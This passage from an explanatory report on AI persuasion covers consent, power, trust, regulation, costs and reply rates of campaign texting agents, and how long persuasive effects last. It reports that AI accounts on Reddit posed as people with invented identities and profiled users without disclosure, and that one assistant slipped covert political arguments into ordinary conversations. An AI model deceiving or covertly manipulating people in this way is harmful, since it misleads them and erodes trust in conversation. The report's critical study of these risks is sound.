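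They also argue that reasons count as rational persuasion only if the listener can follow them, so an argument full of unintelligible technical terms is manipulation disguised as reasoning. The AI that beat elite debaters made its many claims in plain English, so its case is different. But if part of its advantage came from giving people no time to think of objections, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it might have, that part is hard to call rational persuasion.

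### What people would have to agree to

People often ask to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues mention coaching and weight management, where customers want someone to push them. A person who signs up for an AI running coach has agreed to the conversations, to the purpose of the conversations, and probably to the use of their exercise records. Someone can agree to one of these without agreeing to the others.

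Suppose a voter replies "Sure" to the text "Do you have a minute to talk about schools?" The reply shows that the voter agreed to chat about schools, but not that they agreed to an attempt to change their vote or to the use of a file on their age, party and past donations. A voter who replies "Who is this?" hasn't even agreed to the chat.

The strongest part of the researchers' defense is that the Reddit users had publicly asked strangers to change their minds, and so had agreed to more than most people ever do. But they had not agreed to be persuaded by undisclosed AI, which the forum excluded, and nobody had asked them whether a model could profile them from their old posts.

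A campaign could ask for all three in its first message. The agent would say that it is an AI, name the campaign, state which of the voter's views it is meant to change and what information it already has about them, and ask whether to go on. It would treat silence as a refusal. Before moving from schools to a request for a donation, it would ask again. The first message would still be uninvited, but a single short question is a small imposition.

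Agreement of this kind has limits. A grieving widower who agrees to discuss a flu vaccination hasn't agreed to let the agent exploit his fear of dying alone. It is less clear whether someone who agrees to hear a campaign's case has also agreed to let a system pick each reply for its predicted effect. People know roughly what to expect from a salesperson, but few would guess that software had compared a dozen answers to find the one most likely to persuade them. An agent that chooses its replies this way should probably tell people that it does.

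Much of this would do little to reduce a campaign's persuasiveness once a conversation had begun. In the experiments described earlier, announcing the AI's aim did not clearly make it less persuasive, and using personal data made it only slightly more so. The main effect would be that fewer people agree to start. If asked clearly, some people who might otherwise have drifted into the conversation would decline, and they are the people whose consent is most doubtful.

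### Whether human canvassers do the same thing

Human canvassers don't ask for this kind of consent. They knock on the door, often with a list of who lives there and how often those people vote, and start talking. Most people find this annoying at worst. If this approach is acceptable for a volunteer, defenders of AI persuasion can ask why an agent that openly makes the same case should need special permission.

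A voter who gets a polite call from Ashley isn't wronged more when a thousand other people get one too, but scale also increases how many calls each voter gets. People tolerate canvassers partly because campaigns can't afford to send many. If 40 campaigns and charities each texted a voter once a week, the voter would get nearly six messages a day, and each sender could truthfully say it had sent only one that week. Senders might therefore need permission to contact people once canvassing is almost free, even though they didn't need it when canvassers were scarce.

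An AI's tirelessness matters most for people who find it hard to end a conversation. Burtell and Woodside observe that difficult people wear out human partners, who eventually leave, while an AI has unlimited "social stamina" and can contact someone as often as is most effective. Human callers have limited time, so they eventually stop pressing even a lonely person who is glad of the company. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that humanlike appeals work especially well on people looking for social connection. But operators can fix this problem by limiting the length of conversations and the number of contacts, so it supports limits more than a ban.

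The remaining difference is that a human canvasser can change their mind. Someone who spends ten minutes explaining why a policy would ruin their business might persuade a volunteer, who might then tell the campaign or quit. An AI agent instructed to defend the policy will keep defending it to the next person.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Professional fundraisers also stick to their case whatever they hear, and few people think this makes a charity's doorstep appeal immoral. Some agents do give way. When Costello and colleagues told a model to promote conspiracy theories truthfully, it sometimes argued against the theories instead. The candidate can listen too, as Shamaine Daniels's staff could by reading what voters had told Ashley. But if nobody reads the transcripts, the voter is putting effort into a discussion that can change only the voter's mind, and an agent that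 lets them believe otherwise is deceiving them.

These differences support stricter rules for an AI on how often it contacts people, when it stops, and what it lets them believe about who is listening. They don't show that an AI wrongs people merely by doing what canvassers do.

### Power for whoever owns the persuaders

A campaign that relies on volunteers has to convince them first, and some will refuse to say something cruel or plainly false. Burtell and Woodside warned in 2023 that AI could remove nearly all humans from the process. A candidate whom nobody wants to work for could then contact as many voters as one with thousands of supporters. The same change also helps a candidate like Daniels, who had supporters but little money.

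Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to shift toward those with AI expertise, money, personal data or fewer legal restrictions. They warned that banning commercial persuaders could leave the technology to governments and criminals. If most persuasion came from machines, many people's beliefs could depend on the few people who run those machines. Susser and colleagues raised a similar worry about online manipulation, describing its tools as "concentrated in only a few hands".

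Some of these advantages look smaller given that personal data helps only a little and a laptop-sized model succeeded. Money could still buy better training. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, estimates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, over 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Their method added little to leading commercial models, and nobody knows how much more persuasive a model trained on the larger number of conversations would be.

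An existing audience, such as the users of a popular assistant, is probably a bigger advantage, though Burtell and Woodside don't list it. In the basic income experiment, a cautious attempt to exploit such an audience achieved little, but a company could push harder, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what instructions its model had.

Mass AI persuasion could give power to people who don't already have it. Barnes notes that American universities, newspapers and technology companies employ people who are more left-leaning and less religious than average, so populist movements struggle more to find writers and other creative talent. AI could remove this disadvantage. That would weaken these institutions' influence on public opinion, and whether it would improve public life depends partly on what one thinks of them.

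### Beliefs that nobody can dislodge

Barnes worries mainly about what would happen once many groups had effective AI persuaders. Ideologies already compete, and those that urge followers to convert others and raise their children in the faith tend to grow. Their growth is limited today because children rebel, converts drift away, and false beliefs conflict with experience. Barnes argues that highly persuasive AI could help groups keep their members and pass on their ideas more exactly. An ideology's success would then depend less on its truth and more on how aggressively it spreads.

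People would also have good reason to fear other groups' persuaders, and might let themselves and their children hear only from an AI that shared their views. In extreme cases, society would split into groups that can't reason with one another, or an authoritarian government would use the technology to stay in power permanently. Either way, people would find it harder to discover that they were wrong.

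Barnes considered three systems that might begin this process and guessed how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

| System | What it would do to about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After one conversation of any length, they trust it above other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
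| Companion | After some months, it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice over their friends and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", but they help explain why weak effects in a single conversation aren't fully reassuring. A persuader can succeed without changing someone permanently, as long as it becomes a trusted source and brings the person back before the effect wears off.

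Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among people who tried to manipulate them, so there are probably few easy tricks left. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite enormous efforts to persuade them. Earlier warnings that technology would ruin people's judgment have often proved exaggerated. Barnes rates the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that pursue their own goals, though the two overlap.

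Experiments since then have tested only small parts of this argument. In the basic income study, people's views hardly changed after 12 weeks with an assistant that made covert arguments for eight of those weeks. That counts against the idea that regular use alone makes people easy to steer. But the assistant didn't filter most of their news or act as a companion, and 12 weeks is short compared with a marriage or a childhood. Conversations with AI have also weakened conspiracy beliefs, so the same technology can help people out of a closed set of ideas if they are willing to talk to an AI from outside it, though Barnes fears that eventually they won't be.

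### Trust in conversation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that AI could damage conversation itself. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and argued that making them should be a serious crime, like counterfeiting money. Forged banknotes harm more than the shopkeepers who accept them, because enough forgeries make people stop trusting real notes too.

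The Reddit forum shows how this could happen. Retraction Watch reported that Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether it could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of the article suggested that this trust had always been misplaced. Another replied that they change their mind online only when they sense that they are talking to a real person, and that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI became common there.

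People lie on Reddit too, but rarely through dozens of accounts at once. The false identities also gave readers false evidence about who holds a view. When a Black man says that he opposes Black Lives Matter, readers learn his argument and that at least one Black man holds this view. If an AI invented him, the argument may still be sound, but the comment is no evidence that any Black man agrees with it. Burtell and Woodside warn that large numbers of such accounts could mislead people about how popular an idea is, and that people tend to conform to what they believe others think.

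Dennett's complaint doesn't apply to an agent like Ashley, which announced that it was an AI. But honest labels can't fully restore trust, because unless everyone uses them, an unlabeled message could still come from an AI. The concern about trust also rests more on argument than on measurement so far. The reactions on Reddit show that people felt betrayed, but nobody has shown that the experiment made them less willing to listen to one another.

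### Four imperfect remedies

Burtell and Woodside considered four responses and concluded that none would be airtight.

The simplest response is to prohibit persuasive AI, but almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of making people think better of Thailand. A law broad enough to cover every form of persuasion would ban much of AI, while a narrower one would leave loopholes. Governments could instead allow only a few trusted organizations to use powerful persuaders, but countries would not agree on whom to trust, and one country's rules would do little to stop agents run from another.

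A second response is to make AI agents identify themselves, perhaps with a hidden signature in the text that software can detect. This would address Dennett's complaint more directly than the others. But Burtell and Woodside point out that people may be persuaded even when they know they are talking to an AI, so a label would do little to address the worries about power and entrenched beliefs.

They thought requiring AI to be truthful was more promising. A narrow standard would forbid statements that the system could have known were probably false. A broad one would also forbid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The broad standard is better but much harder to check, especially once AI knows more than its checkers. Training a model to say only what it believes could also backfire if the model learned to believe convenient falsehoods.

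Finally, people could rely on the law, by suing companies whose agents deceive them or by extending the rules on advertising. Burtell and Woodside had found no major successful lawsuit of this kind when they wrote. They also doubted that advertising rules would transfer neatly. US regulators ignore boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers know not to take them seriously, but someone might believe the same words from an assistant they trust.

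The spread of models weakens all four remedies. In 2023, according to Burtell and Woodside, anyone could rent the hardware to run an open model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour. Thieves can also copy a stolen model without limit, unlike stolen uranium. The problem has grown since 2023 because a persuasive model can now fit on a laptop.

An imperfect remedy can still be worth having. The organizations with the largest audiences are AI companies, political parties and big charities, and even imperfect rules could restrain them because they have reputations and money to lose. The influence operations that would ignore such rules have mostly struggled to find an audience, though a forum full of people asking for an argument is an exception. Reddit had removed some of the Zurich accounts for breaking its terms, but the moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers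 told them.

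## How many people could be reached, and at what cost

How urgent such rules are depends partly on how many people an agent could talk to and how much that would cost. Generating the conversations is cheap, and most of the money goes to getting people to start them.

### The cost of generating a conversation

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments comparing AI with human experts, the AI wrote about 1,760 words in a typical six-turn conversation. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. But a model rereads its instructions and the whole conversation before each reply, so it reads much more than it writes.

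Prices vary by model and change often. Suppose a company charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the instructions are 1,000 words long, and the other person types 20 words at a time. Then six replies cost:

text read: 14,400 tokens × $5 per million ≈ $0.07

text written: 2,350 tokens × $25 per million ≈ $0.06

Each conversation costs about 13 cents, so one conversation each with a billion people would cost about $130 million. US campaigns spent more than that on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms.

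The total cost depends on the model and how the operator uses it. In the *Science* experiment, a reward model chose the best of at least 12 drafts for every reply, which would multiply the cost of writing each reply by at least 12.

| Setup | Cost per conversation | Cost for a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| A model at a tenth of the assumed price | $0.013 | $13 million |
| The assumed price | $0.13 | $130 million |
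| The assumed price, with 12 drafts per reply | $0.78 | $780 million |

These figures are illustrative, but they are consistent with the roughly 5 cents Chen and colleagues paid for a much shorter conversation in their 2025 study.

Human persuaders cost far more than AI agents. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33. Randomly chosen ordinary people earned £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. Even at the lower rate, a billion conversations would cost £2.8 billion and occupy about 130,000 full-time workers for a year.

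### Campaign texting in 2026

Several US campaigns used AI agents to text voters in 2026, and their results show how hard it is to start a conversation. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos, a start-up that sells such agents, tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its co-founder Tom Carroll said in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that voters can text the number again at any time before the election and get an immediate answer.

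Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, is "personally pretty against AI" but used an agent because he wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening to them. Agents like his can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The number of voters who reply is therefore more likely to limit a campaign than the agent's capacity to answer them.

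The available reply rates come from the companies that sell these services or the groups that use them, and both have an interest in making the services look good. Vector Political, which specializes in AI texting, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded.

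Tadepalli cites CBS News for the 1.7 percent reply rate mentioned earlier, and adds that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. In a Washington-focused campaign, 2 percent of nearly 71,000 texts got a response, according to two companies' figures published by TelcoNews. The companies also reported a peak rate of 4.77 percent and called it nearly five times the industry standard, which would put the usual rate for political texts at about 1 percent.

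| Source of the figure | Texts sent or people texted | Share with a reply or conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, conversations counted | 2.5 million texts | 0.8–1.2% |
| Vector Political, stated reply rate | not specified | 5–10% |
| Defend Our Courts | over 1.1 million people | about 0.9% |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | not specified | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign | nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |

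Vector's two figures don't obviously agree. A reply rate of 5 to 10 percent on 2.5 million texts would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies, at least four times the number of conversations it reported. Vector may count only longer exchanges as conversations. It says 10 to 20 percent of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts, which would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, a range that includes the reported number of conversations. It may also have texted the same people several times, which would make the share of people who replied higher than the share of texts that got a reply.

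A reply can also be a request to stop. The companies put the opt-out rate in the Washington campaign at less than 1 percent, without giving an exact figure. If they counted opt-outs as responses, up to half of the responses could have come from people who wanted no more texts.

None of these figures shows that AI makes people more willing to reply. Voters decide whether to reply after seeing only the opening text, so the reply rate depends mostly on that text and on whom the campaign contacts. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Andrew Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, says that some people seem more inclined to reply when they know they will be texting with an AI, but he calls this evidence anecdotal.

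Replies may become harder to get as more campaigns use these agents. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR that the texts make her "super, super annoyed" and that she can't tell who is sending them. Apple and other companies have introduced filters that can move such texts out of the main inbox, so some people never see them.

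Human canvassers can still have more conversations than an AI texting program. In the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, volunteers and staff had more than 25,605 one-on-one conversations at the door and by phone, according to the Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025). That is about two and a half times the number of people who replied to the AI in 2026. But the AI's conversations took less than three weeks and presumably far less labor.

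### From a million texts to changed minds

We can use the reply rates to estimate how many minds a texting campaign might change. Suppose a campaign texts a million people at an assumed price of 3 cents each. It also pays 13 cents in computing costs for everyone who replies, although many will stop after one message.

The other assumptions come from figures already given:

- The reply rate is 0.9 percent in the cautious case, as in Wisconsin, 1.7 percent in the middle case, and 10 percent in the optimistic case, the top of Vector's range.
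- Between 10 and 20 percent of those who reply have a real conversation, using Vector's figures for people who exchange at least ten texts.
- The conversation moves people by 3 percentage points in the cautious case, about as much as the larger voting gap in the US election experiment. In the optimistic case it moves them by 13 points, as in the experiment on college tuition. The middle case uses 8 points, halfway between them.
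- About 38 percent of the effect remains after five weeks, as in the tuition experiment.

| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 9,000 | 17,000 | 100,000 |
| People who have a real conversation | 900 | 2,550 | 20,000 |
| People changed immediately | 27 | 204 | 2,600 |
| People still changed after five weeks | 10 | 78 | 988 |
| Total cost | $31,200 | $32,200 | $43,000 |
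| Cost per lasting change | about $3,000 | about $415 | about $44 |

In the optimistic case, almost a hundred times as many people change their minds as in the cautious one, but they are still fewer than one in a thousand of those texted. In the middle case, computing is only about 7 percent of the cost, so using a free model would save little. Doubling the reply rate would nearly halve the cost per changed mind.

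All three cases could be too generous. They assume that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as people in paid experiments, and they leave out staff time and the cost of setting up the agent. Many of those who answer may also support the candidate already. But the cases also leave out any effect of the opening text or of short exchanges, which might persuade a few people too.

The estimate also leaves out the value of what a campaign learns from the texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, describes them as "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". A campaign that wants to know what worries voters might find the texts worthwhile even if they persuade nobody.

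Texting could pay for itself more easily in fundraising. The Washington campaign received 115 contributions from its nearly 71,000 texts, according to the companies. At the same assumed prices, each contribution would have cost about $20. A charity with that result would raise more than it spent if its average gift were $50, although some of those donors might also have given in response to an ordinary text with a link.

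The companies' figures here should also be read with care. The companies say nearly 14 percent of the people who engaged became donors, but with a 2 percent response rate, that would be about 200 people. They may be using "engaged" to mean more than replying.

### Chatbots compared with advertisements

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the share of people who change their minds.

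For the conventional method, they used an advertisement on YouTube that viewers can't skip. Based on campaign practitioners' experience in 2024, they assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. In their experiment, a video of a human advocate had raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. But those participants had to watch it and had instructions to pay attention. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1 percent of the effect, or 0.05 points:

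$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

For the chatbot, they also used a lasting effect of 5 points but made no reduction for real-world conditions. They recruited people in three ways:

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invitation in a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid research participants | $2.39 | $48 |

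Computing cost only about 5 cents of each conversation. The rest went on advertisements, payments to participants and Prolific's fees.

Both Meta figures count anyone who typed at least one message. With the $1 offer, 102 people did so, but only 73 typed a second message, so the payment may have attracted some people who sent a greeting and then left. Counting only the 73 who continued raises the cost from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

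The comparison depends heavily on the 1 percent assumption, which was the lowest of the expert guesses described earlier. Their median was 14 percent. At the median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Advertisements are cheaper than even the Prolific conversations if they keep more than about 2 percent of their experimental effect.

Chen and colleagues support their caution by citing a review of 49 field experiments that found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections, and research showing that experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. But the same caution should apply to the chatbot. If its effect outside the experiment were only 14 percent as large, the cost would rise to between about $340 and $530.

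The results therefore don't show that chatbots are cheaper. They also count a changed opinion about college tuition as a vote, but people can change their minds about one policy and still vote for the same party.

The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has nearly the same figures. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, it gives a cost of $48 to $75 for the chatbot and $100 for the conventional method, but still concludes that conventional methods are easier to scale.

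The researchers reached that conclusion because few people were available to talk to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain only about 5,500 votes. Meta has a much larger audience, but fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw the $1 offer typed at least two messages. YouTube, by contrast, estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, and the researchers calculated that it would produce 21,000 votes.

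The difference in scale between Meta and YouTube is smaller than it seems. The 57,000 votes estimated earlier for the $1 offer are 0.044 percent of the 130 million adults who would see it, and the YouTube figure is 0.05 percent. The chatbot estimate is less certain because it assumes that the response from 8,253 people would hold among 130 million. The researchers suggest it might not, since people tend to respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

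Newer models could make each conversation more persuasive. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, talking with a model raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with about 13 in the earlier study. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47. However, a better model would not make more people click on the advertisement.

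### Phone calls and existing assistants

An AI phone call costs more than a text conversation because it also needs a phone line and speech software. At an assumed 10 cents a minute, a ten-minute call would still cost $1, less than Chen and colleagues spent to recruit one person. Getting people to pick up and stay on the line is harder than paying for the calls. Landlines have declined, and many people who picked up Ashley's calls for Shamaine Daniels gave one-word answers. Daniels's spokesperson said in the iNFOnews report that nothing replaces live one-on-one conversations.

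Phone agents also seem to have spread more slowly than texting agents. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026, more than two years after Ashley's first calls, a Republican operative still described persuasive AI phone calls as a future development. US law restricts calls with AI-generated voices more tightly than calls from human volunteers.

The companies that run AI assistants have the largest audiences. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots each week.

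Only some of those conversations offer a chance for political persuasion. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. That is small compared with assistants' total use, but more than 20 times the number of conversations Vector had in about half a year of texting.

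The company that runs an AI assistant could instruct it to argue for a candidate, but in the eight-week experiment on basic income, slipping arguments into ordinary conversations changed few minds. An outside campaign can only try to influence the information the assistant finds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if they use AI widely, which would also limit how often they give an assistant a reason to discuss politics.

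For other purposes, the best channel may be an organization people already deal with. The Chinese trial of a chatbot about HPV vaccination recruited parents through their daughters' school classes. A school or clinic can introduce an agent to people who have a reason to listen, while a campaign that texts strangers must first explain who it is.

### Reaching people worldwide

A billion conversations would cost about $130 million to generate at the assumed price, but a sender would struggle to find a billion people willing to have them. At a 1.7 percent reply rate, getting a billion replies would take about 59 billion texts, or roughly seven for every person on Earth. At 3 cents each, the texts would cost nearly $1.8 billion. If only 15 percent of replies led to a real conversation, a billion conversations would take almost 400 billion texts, and people would stop reading them long before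 that.

Paying people directly would avoid some of this. Chen and colleagues spent $2.39 per conversation on Prolific, and at that rate a billion conversations would cost about $2.4 billion. Small payments might attract more people in poorer countries, where a dollar buys more. But no site like Prolific has a billion registered participants, so a sender would have to find and pay people who have never taken an online survey.

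Some countries may have better channels for reaching people than the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. An agent in an app that people already use to talk with friends might get more replies than one that texts strangers. It might also annoy people more, and the app's owner could block it. US reply rates are therefore a poor guide to reply rates in these countries.

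Roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and several hundred million adults can't read. A voice agent could reach many of them over an ordinary phone. At the assumed 10 cents a minute, ten-minute calls to a billion people would cost $1 billion, which a large government could afford. However, the two experiments on spoken persuasion are small, and the larger took place in the UK. They provide little evidence of how a farmer who has never used a chatbot would respond to an unexpected call from one.

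Language affects the quality of conversations more than their cost. Models often need more tokens to write the same sentence in a language such as Burmese or Amharic than in English, but a conversation that took three times as many would still cost only about 39 cents at the assumed price. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, and Carroll says Convos's agent can reply in any language. But a model can write fluently in a language and still know little about local politics, or make mistakes that the operator's staff miss because they can't read the language. A global program would need people to check conversations in each language, and they would cost much more than the tokens.

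The persuasive effect may also vary between countries. In the *Nature* election study, the models shifted Canadians' views nearly three times as much as Americans', even though both countries are rich and the participants did much the same task. A campaign in Nigeria or Indonesia could have a larger effect than in either country, or no effect at all.

Most of the experiments described here took place in the United States or the UK. The Chinese trial is an encouraging exception because it measured vaccinations and bookings among parents outside a paid survey, but the schools had already identified suitable families. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on manipulation included people in India but measured what happened once a conversation had begun. A global estimate would also need data on reply rates and lasting effects from the places where most people live.

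## Whether the effects last and survive opposition

The estimates for texting campaigns assumed that about 38 percent of a conversation's effect remains after five weeks and that no rival is talking to the same voters. Several research teams have tested the first assumption by surveying people again, but there is very little direct evidence on the second.

### How much of the effect remains

To find out whether an effect lasted, researchers ask both groups the same questions again weeks or months later. They divide the later gap between the groups by the first gap to get the share of the effect that remains, which can be compared across studies that used different scales.

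| Subject and persuader | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, AI (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British political issues, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates, AI (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | about a third |
| Immigration, AI (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Immigration, video of a human (the same experiment) | 5 weeks | 56% |
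| Conspiracy theories, AI (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | nearly all |
| British policy proposals, AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | median 10 months | 14% |
| British policy proposals, humans (the same experiments) | median 10 months | 5%, indistinguishable from zero |

The figure for election candidates comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study by Lin and colleagues.

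Apart from the conspiracy experiments, the conversations lost between two fifths and two thirds of their effect in about a month. How much of the effect lasts also depends on how it is measured. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested initially moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three immigration questions. Five weeks later the shift was 0.206 points, or about 57 percent of the original. The 38 percent figure comes from the same experiment, but it counts only how many people supported in-state tuition. Someone whom the chatbot moved just past neutral can stop counting as a supporter while keeping most of the shift. A campaign needs supporters, so 38 percent is the safer figure for planning.

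The longest follow-up is from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI ahead by only 1.5 points.

Given the margin of error, the AI's remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3 to 26 percent of the original effect. The human persuaders could also have kept as much as a quarter of theirs, so it is unclear whether the AI's effect fades more slowly. There was some reason to expect it to fade faster, because the AI's long, rapid messages left people little time to think of objections, and opinions changed without much thought tend to change back. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading. Human canvassers might have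 a more lasting effect in person, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which such conversations durably changed political attitudes.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. About 14 percent of the effect remained after ten months, whereas an effect that shrank to 38 percent of its size every month would fall to 14 percent after two months and practically nothing after ten. This compares different studies, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests a small part of the change can last a long time. A campaign that wants the larger, temporary part would have to talk to people shortly before they vote.

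The conspiracy experiments are the exception. Their effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to the paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab. The summary that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published with their data reports that belief in conspiracy theories the conversations had not covered also fell. The effect may have lasted because people seldom hear new arguments about the moon landing, while they hear about immigration every week. Another possible explanation is that the model answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, so they had fewer reasons left to believe it. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

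It matters less that persuasion fades when the aim is a single action. A donation helps the charity even after the donor's enthusiasm fades, and a vaccination still protects the patient. But the charity can't assume that the donor will give again. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The comparison group had only 341 people even in the original experiment, so the follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect.

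### People who don't come back

Follow-up results describe only the people who answer the second survey. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 66 percent of participants (3,412 of 5,198) did so. In the comparison of AI with human experts, about 69 percent did.

If similar people drop out of each group, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to people who ignore follow-up surveys. It is a bigger problem if the conversation itself affects who returns.

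A follow-up survey can show a lasting effect that doesn't exist if the chatbot affects who responds. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a chatbot about a policy and another 1,000 do not. A month later, half of each group supports the policy, so the chatbot's effect has disappeared. In the comparison group, 350 supporters and 350 opponents answer the survey. In the chatbot group, 400 supporters but only 300 opponents answer, because some opponents found the chatbot irritating. Support is 50 percent among respondents in the comparison group and 57 percent among those in the chatbot group, so the researchers would report a lasting effect of 7 points.

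In this example 700 people return from each group, so equal return rates don't rule out bias from selective dropout. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people returned about equally often after talking with AI and with humans, but they also gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the result. The AI still led after both checks. They calculated the initial 12.9 points and the later 1.9 from the same conversations, so a change in who was answering can't explain the decline.

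They had not registered the follow-up in advance, as they had the main experiments, but they used the same statistical models.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

An agent could make up for fading by talking to people again. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, however many they have already had, and 38 percent of any shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect just after each conversation would approach:

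10 ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 16 points

The effect would then fall to about 6 points before the next one, so monthly repetition would maintain a moderate effect without building a very large one.

With weekly conversations, the same formula gives about 47 points if the effect fades steadily. That would take someone from firm opposition to the middle of the scale, or from the middle almost to full agreement. A shift that large seems unlikely, because later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard. The result depends mainly on how much less persuasive the second, third and fourth conversations are, and there is little evidence on this.

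*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each had one conversation a week with an AI model for four weeks in spring 2025. They discussed climate change, anxiety about math or health misinformation, and each person kept the same topic and model throughout. After every conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

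These data can show whether a person reports more change in the fourth week than in the first and, because the researchers assigned the models randomly, whether people reported more change with one model than with another. But everyone in the data set had all four conversations, so the data cannot show how their opinions would have developed after one conversation or none. Participants also judged their own change, which is less reliable than asking for their opinions before and after.

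The conversations also differed from those a campaign would hold. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and to keep replies to about 100 words. They gave participants cards suggesting ways to challenge the model. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks, and 770 of them passed the quality checks. An agent that needs four conversations to persuade someone would probably also lose many people before the last one.

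The eight-week experiment on basic income had a proper comparison group and found no sign of an effect building up. But the assistant made only short, occasional remarks on the subject, so the experiment tested repeated hints rather than repeated arguments. Many participants in the comparison of AI with human experts also had several conversations, but never two on the same issue within an experiment.

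Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If they do, this would mainly benefit assistants and companions that people already use every week. A campaign that gets one or two replies per 100 texts would have trouble arranging even a second conversation.

### When rivals have agents too

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the same people talk with chatbots arguing for opposing sides. Two experiments described earlier come fairly close. When GPT-4o first promoted a conspiracy theory and then corrected its own false claims, participants ended up believing the theory less, on average, than they had at the start. When voters read articles promoting election rumors right after an AI had refuted them, the refutation still had an effect, and about 60 percent of that effect remained after the election. A later message can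 therefore reverse an earlier one's effect or leave part of it intact. In both experiments, however, the facts supported the AI that opposed the false claims.

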